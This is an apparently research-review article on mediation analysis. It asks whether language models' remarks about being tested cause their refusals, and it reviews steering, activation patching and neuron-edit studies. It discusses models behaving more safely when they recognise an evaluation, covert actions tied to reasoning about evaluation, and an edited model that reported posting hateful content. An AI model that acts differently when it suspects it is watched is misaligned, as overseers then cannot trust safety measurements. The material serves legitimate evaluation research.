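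The political scientists Bullock, Green and Ha argued in 2010 that mediation is far harder to establish than the popularity of this method suggests. When researchers observe the mediator without manipulating it, unmeasured causes of both mediator and outcome are likely to bias γ. Manipulating the mediator helps only if the manipulation changes no other mediator. Because effects differ between individuals, even accurate estimates of average effects can mislead.

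As in one form of the surrogate paradox, the edit may change mentions on some prompts while mentions affect refusal only on others. Suppose the edit lowers mentions by 60 points on only the first half of the prompts, and a mention raises refusal by 40 points on only the second half. The edit then changes no refusals through mentions. But multiplying the average effects, −30 and +20 points, gives an indirect effect of −6 points, the same as in the worked example. Researchers would miss this mistake even with perfect experiments on each link separately. They could find it by estimating both links for each prompt, which is feasible with a model because they can run each prompt many times.

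Imai and colleagues acknowledge warnings of this kind from the same group. Their reply is a **sensitivity analysis**, which measures how badly the premise about the mediator would have to fail before the conclusion changed. An unmeasured common cause of P and Y makes the two error terms correlated:

ρ = Corr(ε₂, ε₃)

Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. The researcher recalculates the indirect effect for other values of ρ and finds the value at which the effect is zero.

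They apply this to an experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in which 136 students watched a news report about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version presented the rally as a free speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. The estimated total effect of the public-order version was to lower tolerance for the Klan by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, but the 95 per cent interval included zero. The estimated indirect effect, through the importance students attached to public order, was −0.51 (−0.97 to −0.05).

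The indirect effect would stay negative unless ρ were below −0.68, though its interval would start to include zero at about −0.49. The obvious common cause is political ideology. Conservatives tend to care more about public order and are sometimes more sympathetic to groups like the Klan, which would make ρ positive. The true indirect effect would then be further from zero than the estimate, so ideology would not reverse its sign.

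This answers only part of the objection. Imai and colleagues show that without the premise about the mediator, the data are compatible with any value of ρ and any indirect effect, so researchers have to argue from other knowledge that a large ρ is implausible. Their analysis also leaves out common causes that the treatment affects, such as the word "dangerous" in the example above. It also assumes the direction of influence, although a student's opinion of the rally could also shape how much she says she values public order.

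For language models, the other knowledge can come from experiments that cut or insert the sentence about testing. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, keeping a sentence about a safety test raised refusal by about 4 points. If a mention in the worked example caused only 4 points of the difference in refusal and a common cause accounted for the other 16, the indirect effect would be −0.30 × 0.04 = −0.012 instead of −0.06, and almost all of the fall in refusals would be direct.

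### Copying an internal state from one run into another

The natural effects all involve a combination such as Y(1, P(0)), where the edit is present but the mediator takes the value it would have without the edit. Naimi et al. (2014) review a long dispute over such "cross-world" quantities, which combine what would happen to one individual under two different treatments. As with principal stratification, the obstacle is that researchers see each patient under only one treatment. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues that a natural direct effect is empirically meaningful only if someone can explain how to carry out the intervention in practice.

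With a neural network, somebody can. An experimenter can record any of the model's activations in one run and copy them into another run on the same prompt. Interpretability researchers call this activation patching. Let A be the activations of some component that comes after the edit. The procedure is then:

1. Run the unedited model and record A(0) and the outcome Y(0, A(0)).
2. Run the edited model on the same prompt and record A(1) and Y(1, A(1)).
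3. Run the edited model again, replacing A with the recorded A(0). The outcome is Y(1, A(0)).
4. Run the unedited model again, replacing A with A(1). The outcome is Y(0, A(1)).

The last two steps give the cells that no human study can observe, so both orders of the split can be calculated. Because the experimenter sets A, no hidden common cause of A and Y can bias the result, and the premise about the mediator is no longer needed. As before, this works cleanly only if the model's random choices are the same in every run.

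The procedure is easiest to interpret when the outcome is the next word. In a long rollout, the copied state may change one word, after which the two runs produce different text and their positions no longer match. The rest of the effect then passes through the text as well as through A.

### What patching can get wrong

Patching measures the effect that passes through a component, but it doesn't show whether that component represents awareness. Patching may also place a copied state in a setting where it never normally occurs. The counterfactual notation assumes that the outcome depends only on the mediator's value, not on how that value came about, and Imai and colleagues point out that this assumption can be false.

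A further problem is that almost any foreign activation will change a model's output somewhat. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied this in a setting with a known cause. He prefaced multiple-choice questions with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option, which raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. When asked to explain their answers, the models hardly ever mentioned the expert. He wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation still drew on the expert's endorsement.

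In the most promising case, he found a direction in the activations that predicted almost perfectly (R² = 0.95) which option the expert had named. In all three repetitions, editing the activations along this direction changed the model's output more than editing along a random direction with matching geometry, so the result passed the usual control. But when he scrambled the labels and fitted a direction by the same procedure, that direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect.

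Eftekharizadeh therefore counts only the part of an effect that exceeds such a control as evidence about the variable. By this standard, none of his methods established that the explanations used the cue in the three main models. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control edits differed in size. He adds that failing this test leaves the question open, since the cue might act through a part of the network he did not test.

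Editing only part of a component, such as a single direction, can give a wrong result even when the direction separates the two conditions perfectly. Suppose a component has two activations, a and b. Activation a is 1 when the model recognises a test and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use b, which raises refusal, but b is 0 in every normal run. Recognition therefore has no effect on refusal through this component.

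| | a | b | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run with recognition | 1 | 0 | None |
| Run without recognition | 0 | 0 | None |
| Without recognition, whole component copied from the run with it | 1 | 0 | None |
| Without recognition, only the diagonal direction copied | 0.5 | 0.5 | Refusal rises |

The diagonal direction points equally along a and b. Copying the difference between the two runs along it changes both activations by 0.5, and the change in b raises refusal through a path that the model never uses by itself. The diagonal still looks like a direction for recognition, because a differs between the runs and so they differ along the diagonal too. Directions found by searching for large effects on refusal are especially likely to create such a path. Copying the whole component is a useful check, because here it correctly gives no effect.

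### Does steering change confidence or the decision?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) applied mediation analysis to activation steering to test whether a language model declines to answer a question because its confidence is low. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, 500 factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. The steering direction was the difference in the model's average activations between questions where it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and questions where that preference was slight.

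Steering had a large total effect. Abstention fell from 66.5 per cent with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0 per cent with the strongest push towards high confidence. Kumaran and colleagues then divided this effect between two mediators. One was the **confidence shift**, meaning the change in the probability of the best real answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining. The other was the **policy shift**, meaning the change in how likely the model was to abstain at a given level of confidence. The estimates below are changes in the log-odds of abstaining for each unit of steering:

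| Path | Estimate (95% interval) | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Through the confidence shift | −0.55 (−0.65 to −0.47) | 67.1% |
| Through the policy shift | −0.22 (−0.24 to −0.19) | 26.2% |
| Direct | −0.32 | 39% |
| Total | −0.82 | |

Kumaran and colleagues report that the two mediators together account for 93.3 per cent of the effect. Their estimate of the direct effect is 39 per cent of the total, rather than the remaining 7 per cent, so the three shares add up to 132 per cent. They explain that the paths need not sum to the total in a model of log-odds, and they consider the relative contributions still interpretable. Lange, Vansteelandt and Bekaert (2012) are stricter, describing the standard regression approach as fundamentally flawed except in linear models without interactions.

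The definition of the confidence shift is a more serious problem. Gemma always gave its most likely response, so it abstained exactly when abstaining had a higher probability than the most likely real answer. The confidence shift is the change in the gap between those two probabilities, so together with a question's starting gap it determines whether the model abstains. Any intervention that changed abstention would therefore appear to work through this mediator, even one that only biased the model towards option five. Kumaran and colleagues avoid this elsewhere in the study by measuring confidence on a version of the questions without the option to abstain. The policy shift has a similar weakness, since they calculate it from curves fitted to the abstentions.

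The steering study states two assumptions for a causal reading: nothing unmeasured confounds steering with abstention, and steering changes confidence before confidence changes abstention. The first is safe because the experimenters control the steering. The second is doubtful when confidence and the decision to abstain both come from the same set of output probabilities. The analysis also needs a third assumption, which the study doesn't list, that nothing else affects both confidence and abstention. Comparing each question with itself removes stable differences between questions, and the share of the effect passing through confidence stayed at about 71 per cent after adjusting for difficulty. Neither step accounts for side effects of the steering, such as a general change in caution that alters both the probabilities and the decision.

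The study has other, better evidence that confidence plays a role. In four models, confidence measured before the option to abstain was introduced predicted which questions the model would later decline, much better than question difficulty did. The study doesn't settle how much of the steering effect passed through that confidence. Researchers could test this by applying the same steering to the questions without the option to abstain and using the resulting change in confidence as the mediator, because that change could not already reflect a decision to abstain.

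## Experiments that change the proxy on its own

If a sentence about testing influences a model's answer, adding or deleting that sentence while leaving everything else unchanged should change the answer. This tests the arrow from P to Y. Researchers can run the test on a language model by stopping it partway through its reasoning, editing the text and letting it continue. They can rarely intervene so directly in studies of people, but the designs statisticians have developed for those studies show what the test has to assume.

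### Setting a mediator or nudging it

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often reject unfair offers. In 2006, Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt a region at the front of the brain and find out what it contributes to these rejections. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) uses this case to illustrate the **parallel design**, in which researchers randomly divide participants between two experiments. In the first, they randomise only T, here a fair or an unfair offer. In the second, they randomise T and also set the mediator P, here the activity of the brain region. The first experiment gives the total effect and the second gives the direct effect. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect.

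The subtraction needs two assumptions. One is **consistency**, which means that a given value of P affects Y in the same way whether it arose by itself or the researcher imposed it. All of Knoch's participants wore the same apparatus and none knew whether it was active, which makes this more believable. The other is that T and P do not interact:

Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

This has to hold for every individual, because averages can hide an interaction. Suppose that on half of the prompts, an edit adds a mention of testing, and the mention makes the edited model refuse. On the other half, the edit removes the mention, and the edited model refuses only when there is no mention. Mentions then have no average effect on whether the edited model refuses, yet the change in mentions makes it refuse every prompt.

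In the ultimatum game the assumption probably fails, since disturbing the region mattered less when the offer was fair. Without the assumption, researchers can estimate only a range for the indirect effect. That range sometimes excludes zero, but when P and Y each have two values, the range from an experiment that randomises only T always includes zero.

In the **crossover design**, each participant goes through both conditions. The researcher records P in the first round, then switches T and holds P at the recorded value. Imai and colleagues suggest a hiring study in which researchers would send out the real résumés of Black applicants, then send the same résumés under white-sounding names to other, similar employers. Any difference in replies would be an effect of perceived race that does not pass through qualifications. The design assumes consistency and that the first round does not affect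 the second. Such carryover is a serious worry with people, but a language model starts each run with no memory of the last.

Researchers can use **encouragement designs** when they cannot set a mediator, such as anxiety, to a chosen level. They randomise a nudge meant to raise anxiety, for example by asking some participants to write about a frightening event in their lives. The nudge must affect the outcome only through anxiety, and it must not lower anyone's anxiety. This example may fail the second requirement, because writing about an emotion sometimes relieves it.

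| Design | What the researcher does | What it identifies | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Randomises T in one experiment, and both T and P in another | The average indirect effect | Consistency; no interaction in any individual |
| Crossover | Switches T and holds P at its earlier value | The average indirect effect | Consistency; no carry-over between rounds |
| Parallel encouragement | Randomises T, and in one group also a nudge to P | A range for the indirect effect among those who respond to the nudge | The nudge works only through P and never backwards |
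| Crossover encouragement | Switches T and nudges some participants to keep P at its earlier value | The average indirect effect among those who respond to the nudge, if P and Y each have two values | The same, and no carry-over |

Most experiments on stated awareness use only part of the parallel design. They vary P in one unedited model, which gives the effect of a mention in that model. To learn how much of an edit's effect passes through mentions, researchers would also have to vary P in the edited model.

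### Adding and deleting mentions in eight models

In 2026, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff varied mentions of testing in eight open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120b, Qwen3-32B and Kimi K2.5. They used four benchmarks of 500 items each. One scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 4, and another offered choices in situations where misaligned behaviour would be useful. The other two covered moral dilemmas and political opinions.

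For the insertions, they took reasoning that did not mention a test, added a sentence that did, either at the start or about a third of the way through, and let the model continue from there. As a control, they inserted a remark about the model's own thinking that was unrelated to evaluation, so that the comparison would not just measure the effect of inserting text. For the removals, they cut the reasoning just before the first mention of a test and resampled until the model finished without one. The control continuations started just after the mention, which kept it in the reasoning. For each prompt, they also took ten unedited rollouts and compared those that mentioned a test with those that did not.

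The measure of effect size is Cohen's ω. It squares the change in each answer's share, divides by that answer's original share, adds up the results and takes the square root. By convention, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium.

| Comparison | Result, pooled across models |
|---|---|
| Sentence inserted a third of the way through | ω of at most 0.06 on every benchmark |
| Sentence inserted at the start | Larger effects; on political opinion, 11.3 points more noncommittal answers (ω = 0.27) |
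| Mention removed | ω of at most 0.12 |
| Untouched rollouts with and without a mention | At most 3.7 points (ω of at most 0.31), mainly on safety |

A shift of a few percentage points can produce a medium ω if the answer was initially rare. For instance, a rise from 1.5 to 5.2 per cent gives an ω of about 0.30.

The effect depended heavily on where the sentence was inserted. On political opinion, it moved answers by 11.3 points at the start but had almost no effect a third of the way through (ω = 0.01). Knecht and colleagues infer that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards, so that the mention reflects the answer. Early commitment is plausible, but the null result for late insertion shows only that the sentence came too late to matter, not why models write such sentences unprompted. The result at the start also shows that P affects Y, at least for political questions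 and for a sentence the researchers inserted.

The pooled figures hide differences between models. Qwen3-32B accounts for most of the effect on safety, where ω was below 0.08 for each of the other seven models. On political opinion, GPT-OSS-120b moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers (ω = 0.41), while the other models whose answers shifted became more noncommittal. These changes partly cancel in the average. Only the alignment benchmark was flat for every model in every condition.

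### A different result for Kimi K2.5

Aranguri and Bloom reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*. Goodfire, an interpretability company, conducted the study with the UK's AI Security Institute and published it in May 2026. Across about 19 benchmarks, roughly 3 to 6 per cent of rollouts mentioned being evaluated, and refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 percentage points more common in these rollouts than in the others.

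They also compared two versions of an open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. The versions share their training data and differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check rewards correct answers. Mentions of evaluation nearly doubled after the extra training. This narrows down which part of training made mentions more common, but three weeks of training can affect refusal in many ways besides increasing these mentions, so the comparison does not isolate their effect on refusal.

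Aranguri and Bloom ran Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS, a set of harmful requests written in the style of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). They sampled continuations from just before and just after the sentence about testing. The model refused more often when the sentence was kept, and they concluded that the sentence caused the increase.

Kimi K2.5 is also one of the eight models in Knecht and colleagues' study, where its answers to harmful requests barely changed, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation.

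The benchmarks are a more likely explanation for the difference. Knecht and colleagues used released models without jailbreaks, which seldom gave harmful answers in the first place, and they warn that this limits how much safer a mention of testing could make them. If a mention multiplied the odds of refusal by 1.65, it would raise a refusal rate of 50 per cent to 62 per cent, but a rate of 98 per cent to only 98.8 per cent. FORTRESS leaves much more room for an increase. Qwen3-32B refused 44.7 per cent of the time on the 55 FORTRESS requests in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, which were chosen because they drew the most talk of testing. The scoring may add to the difference, because a refusal and a harmless answer can both get a harm score of 0.

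It is less clear whether the sentence has a similar effect in Qwen3-32B. On those 55 requests, the model refused in 79.8 per cent of rollouts that mentioned a safety test and in 34.7 per cent of rollouts that did not. This 45-point gap is a correlation, and some of it may come from which requests prompt the remark or from what the model wrote before making it. The team that chose the requests also tried to isolate the sentence's effect in this model but got no clear result. Both sides of the disagreement have results for Kimi K2.5. These suggest that the sentence has a larger effect on FORTRESS than on a milder benchmark, unless the difference comes from the methods.

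Other behaviours may respond differently. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which inserting or removing reasoning about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions. Written reasoning may affect whether a model hides something more than it affects how the model answers a straightforward harmful request.

### When the mention comes back

The methods could also explain part of the disagreement. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* applied Aranguri and Bloom's cut to Qwen3-32B, but 66 per cent of the continuations from before the sentence still produced the same kind of remark, often in the next sentence. The two sets of continuations therefore differed much less than intended, and the paper does not treat the results as interpretable.

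If a share g of the continuations bring the mention back, and it works just as the original did, the measured difference is

D = (1 − g) × effect of the mention

With g at 0.66, a true effect of 10 points would show up as 3.4.

Knecht and colleagues dealt with this by resampling until a continuation was clean, but this selects unusual rollouts. In an invented example, the reasoning after the cut is wary half the time and relaxed half the time, whether or not the sentence stays in. Wary continuations mention a test 90 per cent of the time and refuse 80 per cent of the time, while relaxed ones mention a test 20 per cent of the time and refuse 40 per cent of the time. Mentioning a test does not affect refusal.

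The refusal rate is 60 per cent when the researcher keeps the sentence and does not select among rollouts. Only one in nine clean continuations is wary, so their refusal rate is 44 per cent. The researcher has thrown away most of the wary rollouts, which makes deleting the sentence appear to lower refusals by 16 points.

Selection of this kind exaggerates the effect of a mention, so it can't easily explain why Knecht and colleagues found such a small effect, but another kind might. They often reached their limit of 20 attempts without getting a clean trace. If those cases drop out, the comparison excludes the prompts on which the model most persistently mentioned being tested, and these may be the prompts where the idea of a test affects its behaviour most.

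A researcher can avoid selecting continuations by treating the position of the cut as an encouragement, since starting before the sentence makes a mention less likely without ruling it out. The researcher keeps every continuation and divides the raw difference in answers by 1 − g, where g is the share of continuations from before the sentence in which a mention comes back. If the cut affects the answer only through the mention, the result is the average effect in rollouts where the cut determines whether a mention appears. Returning mentions make this estimate less precise. With g at 0.66, the margin of error is about three times as wide as it would be if no mention ever came back.

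### Text the model would not have written

Inserted sentences avoid this problem but make the consistency assumption less plausible, because they are **off-policy**, meaning that the model did not generate them. A model that has spent two paragraphs on a chemistry question would rarely write "this may be an evaluation" at exactly that point, and it may ignore the sentence or react to its oddness. Knecht and colleagues' control sentence removes the general effect of being interrupted, but it can't show how the model would have reacted to a remark that followed from its own reasoning. They also used a small set of general sentences for all four benchmarks, while real remarks often refer to the specific request.

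The wording of the inserted text can change refusal rates substantially. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* replaced one sentence in each trace with one of 11 phrases about testing and sampled 50 continuations for each of 52 requests. Refusal rates differed by 21.9 points between a phrase about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. According to the results section, all six safety phrases raised compliance, but according to the discussion, capability phrases lowered refusal. The discussion's version fits the pattern in unaltered traces and is probably the intended one.

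The experiment also compared each phrase with a general one, "The user is testing me", rather than with no mention of a test. It therefore shows that the kind of test mentioned matters, but leaves open whether mentioning a test matters at all. It also suggests another way to get a null result, since sentences with opposite effects can cancel out when averaged together.

### An experiment that could settle it

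Both teams could run Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B on FORTRESS and on Knecht and colleagues' safety benchmark, using insertion, removal with resampling, and the plain cut before or after the sentence. They would keep only requests that the model refuses between, say, 20 and 80 per cent of the time, so that the refusal rate has room to move, and score every answer for both refusal and harm. If the milder benchmark still showed no effect among these requests, ceiling effects would no longer explain the disagreement. If the same model gave different results on the same requests under different methods, the difference would be due to the methods.

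Inserted sentences should come from the model's own rollouts of the same request and go where the model was already likely to say something similar. Aranguri's *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* proposes monitoring awareness with logits, the scores a model gives to possible next words. The same scores could help find suitable places for the insertions and check that the control sentences fit equally well. They would be less useful in a model that recognises tests but is unlikely to say so.

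The experiment would need about 2,450 independent rollouts in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 4 percentage points when refusal is near 50 per cent. Rollouts of the same request resemble each other, so using many different requests is better than running a few requests many times.

### Intermediate steps with a known right answer

If a remark about testing has only a small effect on a refusal, the result is hard to interpret because there is no rule for how the remark should change the refusal. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that have such a rule. In one, a model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric entries true or false, then gives a score that should equal the weighted sum of the entries. In the others, it checks a claim using yes-or-no questions, checks a statement against a table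 using a query, or predicts a program's output by tracing its variables. The researchers edited the intermediate step, left the task unchanged, and asked for the decision again.

One experiment measured how often a model's decision agreed with its own intermediate step, and how often it agreed both before and after that step was edited. Across 12 models, the rate of agreement both before and after the edit was lower by roughly 20 percentage points on three of the four benchmarks, and by about 7 on the table task. The largest drop was for Qwen3-235B on the programs, from 74 to 16 per cent. A model this capable can probably work out the output from the code, so its answer agrees with its trace without depending on it. On the chemistry rubrics, where the score has to come from adding up the entries, the drop for Llama-3.1 70B was only 6 points.

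Some failures might be calculation errors. To check, Somov and colleagues gave eight models a tool that applies the rule, so that a model only had to pass it the edited step. The gap fell below 3 points in most cases, which they take to mean that much of the problem was the difficulty of the calculation. But the tool also stops the model from answering directly from the task, so the improvement does not show whether the failures came from that shortcut or from the difficulty. For the programs, Somov and colleagues themselves think the shortcut is the better explanation.

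Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This may be partly because the corrections were all on items where the model had already gone wrong, which are likely to be harder.

When Somov and colleagues further trained Qwen-3 8B to prefer decisions that followed the edited step, the proxy improved without the behaviour it tracks on the fact-checking task. The model's agreement with its own intermediate answers rose from 72 to 93 per cent and its accuracy from 63 to 92, but agreement both before and after an edit fell from 31 to 29 per cent. Someone who checked only how well the model's decisions matched its stated steps would have thought the decisions had come to depend on them. The same training did work on the chemistry rubrics, where agreement both before and after an edit rose from 52 to 73 per cent.

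### What a null result leaves open

If neither adding nor deleting words about being tested changes a model's answer, those words do not drive the answer, but the model may still have recognised the test and acted on it. Deleting a sentence leaves in place whatever internal state produced it, and Knecht and colleagues suggest that the frequent return of such sentences may mean the model is still aware. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* uses the type-hint organism because extra type hints can reveal awareness that the reasoning does not mention. Feng and colleagues attribute only 4 to 10 per cent of the fall in refusals in one model to the missing words.

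Insertion is harder to interpret because a model that reads "this is a test" in its own reasoning may start to treat the situation as one, in which case the sentence changes M as well as P. If the answer then changes, either the words or the new belief could be the cause. If the answer stays the same although the model's internal recognition has risen, that is evidence against an effect of awareness as well as of the words, at least from that point in the reasoning onwards. Knecht and colleagues' insertions a third of the way through may be such a case. Checking this would require measuring internal recognition just after the inserted sentence and just after the control sentence, using a measure that responds to more than the word "test".

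## A worked case: evaluation awareness and refusal in one model

QwQ-32B is an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of 176 harmful tasks for models with tools such as web search, it refuses 31.0 per cent of the time and mentions a test in its reasoning in 14.0 per cent of rollouts. Feng and colleagues used this model to find out why edits that reduce these mentions also reduce refusals.

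They began with activation steering, using Hua and colleagues' method from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*. Moving QwQ-32B's activations away from those of test prompts and towards those of deployment prompts cut refusals by about a quarter but barely reduced the mentions. The fall in refusals was statistically significant, but the fall in mentions was not (p = 0.073).

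| AgentHarm | Refusals | Mentions of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 31.0% | 14.0% |
| Steered towards deployment | 23.1% | 11.0% |
| 10,000 neurons edited | 22.3% | 1.5% |

Steering left QwQ-32B with most of its mentions but removed a quarter of its refusals. It lost 3 mentions and 8 refusals per 100 rollouts, so refusals are unlikely to depend only on the mentions. The edit in the last row, which fixes the values of neurons that respond to talk of testing, removed almost all the mentions, but refusals fell about as much as they did under steering. When Feng and colleagues edited only 1,000 neurons, the model lost most of its mentions while refusals stayed close to their original level.

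### Three paths from the edit to refusal

Feng and colleagues consider three ways that editing the neurons could reduce refusal: by removing text about testing, by weakening unspoken awareness of testing, or by changing refusal directly.

The direct path is a familiar problem with steering. According to *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), even directions for traits with no explicit tie to refusal, such as openness, can interfere with a model's safety behaviour. The path is easier to examine in single neurons, because each one adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's internal state. Researchers can therefore tell from the weights whether a neuron pushes towards refusal.

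Some of the edited neurons line up closely with the refusal direction at their layer. Among the 10,000 that respond most strongly to sentences about testing, 0.43 per cent do (about 43 neurons), compared with 0.09 per cent of random neurons from the same layers (about 9 in 10,000). Only 3 of the 147 sentences about testing contained explicit refusal wording, so the selection did not simply pick up sentences in which the model was refusing. The edit did not damage the model in general, since accuracy on science and mathematics questions stayed about the same.

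### Requests that never drew a mention

Feng and colleagues ran each of the 440 harmful requests in SorryBench three times in every condition. To block the text path, they kept only the cases in which the reasoning never mentioned a test, either in the untouched model or after any of five edits of increasing size. This left 1,208 of the 1,320 cases.

In these cases the untouched model refused 56.5 per cent of the time. The rate was 46.4 per cent with 30,000 neurons edited and 54.5 per cent with 30,000 random neurons edited. The drop in refusals grew with the size of the edit, from 0.1 points for 1,000 neurons to 3.1 for 5,000, 5.5 for 10,000 and 9.3 for 20,000. Missing mentions cannot account for these drops, so at least one of the internal paths must contribute to them.

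Comparing cases selected by something the edit changes can create a spurious effect, but this is unlikely to matter much here. After Feng and colleagues excluded the cases where the untouched model mentioned a test, they excluded only four more because an edited model mentioned one. A more realistic worry is that some of the remaining reasoning may still have contained hints of a test. The AI model that labelled the reasoning put remarks that the scenario looked fictional or simulated in a separate category, and these did not count as mentions of a test. An edit that removed such remarks could still have affected refusal by changing the written reasoning.

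Feng and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment. They took the 108 untouched rollouts that did mention a test, kept the reasoning up to the end of the first sentence that mentioned it, and edited the neurons only from there on. Refusals fell by at most 2.2 points. The sentence may have protected the refusal, but the refusal may also have been settled before the model wrote it, since the untouched model refused in 95.6 per cent of continuations from the same point. Feng and colleagues rightly put more weight on the cases without mentions.

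### An edit that leaves the refusal component alone

Feng and colleagues designed a second version of the edit to separate the two internal paths. They first found a refusal direction for each layer. This is the average difference in the model's internal state, at the end of the prompt, between requests it refuses at least 80 per cent of the time and requests it complies with at least that often.

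Let Δ be the change that the plain edit makes to a layer's output, and r the refusal direction at that layer, with length one. The second version makes the change

Δ′ = Δ − (r · Δ)r

which is Δ without the part that lies along r. If the plain edit moves the output 3 units away from refusal and 4 units in some unrelated direction, the second version keeps the 4 and drops the 3.

On AgentHarm, both versions of the edit made mentions of testing similarly rare, but the version that preserves the refusal component restored some of the refusals. One task asked the model to post hateful comments about refugees. The unedited model wrote that the request might be a test and refused. After the plain edit, it didn't mention a test and reported that it had published the posts. After the edit that preserves the refusal component, it refused without mentioning a test.

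### Dividing up the fall for 10,000 neurons

Feng and colleagues then compared three conditions on the full set of SorryBench requests:

| Condition | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| A: untouched | 59.7% |
| B: 10,000 neurons edited | 54.0% |
| C: the same edit with the refusal component preserved | 57.3% |

The fall from A to B is 5.7 points. B and C differ only in the refusal component, so the component accounts for the 3.3 points between them. Feng and colleagues divide the remaining 2.4 points, between A and C, according to whether the untouched rollout mentioned a test. They attribute changes in rollouts that mentioned one to missing text, and changes in the rest to weaker awareness "and other internal changes".

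Out of 1,320 rollouts, the edit cost about 75 refusals. Roughly 3 of them (4 per cent) fall under missing text, 29 (39 per cent) under awareness and other internal changes, and 43 (57 per cent) under the refusal component. Feng and colleagues repeated the calculation for two other sizes of edit. The brackets give 95 per cent intervals:

| Neurons edited | Fall in refusals | Missing text | Awareness and other internal changes | Refusal component |
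|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

We can learn almost nothing about the split from the smallest edit, because the total fall is too small to divide. For the two larger edits, the refusal component and the internal changes both clearly contribute, but the missing text could contribute nothing.

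Missing text accounts for 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points of the fall in refusals at every edit size. As the edit gets larger, the internal changes grow from 1.2 to 4.4 points and the refusal component from 1.6 to 4.5. Editing 5,000 neurons removes nearly all the mentions, so larger edits have little text left to remove, but refusals keep falling.

The share for text is small partly because QwQ-32B rarely mentions a test on SorryBench, doing so in only 108 of the 1,320 untouched rollouts. Even if the edit had reversed every refusal among those 108, losing those mentions could have lowered the overall refusal rate by no more than about 8 points. Feng and colleagues found far more mentions with other models and benchmarks, in up to 51.8 per cent of rollouts, and the same effect per mention would change the overall rate more in those cases. They calculated the split for only one model on one benchmark,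 so the 4 per cent should not be applied to others.

### Is the middle share really awareness?

Feng and colleagues describe the 39 per cent as an upper bound on what weaker awareness contributed in rollouts that did not mention a test. That holds only if the other internal changes did not raise refusals. If they did, they offset part of the effect of weaker awareness, and the true figure is higher. Awareness may also have weakened in the rollouts that did mention a test, where the method attributes the effect to missing text.

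The more obvious danger is that little of the figure comes from awareness. Random edits give some idea of how much general disturbance can change refusals. In the cases without mentions, the published differences imply that editing 10,000 random neurons lowered refusals by 1.4 points. The internal changes from the targeted edit of that size come to only 2.2 points, so disturbance might explain more than half of them. The evidence for awareness is better at 20,000 neurons, where the random edit raised refusals by 0.4 points and the internal changes come to 4.4 points.

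Some of the effect that the method attributes to awareness and other internal changes may also come from refusal itself. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from two smaller models by several methods. A single direction was enough to switch refusals of harmful requests on or off, but in one of the models distinct directions did this about equally well. An edit that preserves one direction in QwQ-32B could therefore still weaken refusal along another, and the method would misattribute that weakening. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their directions do not capture everything that controls refusal. When they used one direction from layer 44 throughout, instead of a separate one for each layer, their two estimates for the refusal component were 35 and 55 per cent.

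Supporting the awareness reading requires independent evidence that the edit weakened recognition of the test. Feng and colleagues looked for it with a probe. They showed the model 280 short texts, each once with the answer "Testing" and once with the answer "Deployment", and took the average difference in activations as the direction for awareness. On 120 other texts, the probe scored 0.814 at separating real testing texts from deployment texts, where 0.5 is guessing. This score is slightly inflated because they chose the best layer using the same 120 texts.

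They then applied the largest edit, of 30,000 neurons, and measured how far the probe score fell on fixed text:

| Text scored | VEA neurons edited | Random neurons edited | Random as a share of targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that mention a test | 4.09 | 0.48 | 12% |
| Prompts, before any reasoning | 1.98 | 1.07 | 54% |

The targeted edit stands out clearly on sentences that mention a test. But the "VEA neurons" were selected for their response to such sentences, and several of the most selective ones directly promote words such as "test". The fall in measured evaluation awareness may therefore partly reflect a weaker tendency to talk about testing.

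The probe's scores on the prompts are a better check, since the model has not yet written anything. On the prompts, the random edit lowered the score by more than half as much as the targeted edit did. Random edits hardly changed how often the model mentioned tests, so the score can evidently fall by about one unit without a visible loss of recognition. The targeted edit's additional 0.91 units are very unlikely to be chance, so the targeted neurons do affect the probe's score more than random ones, but what the probe detects is still unknown.

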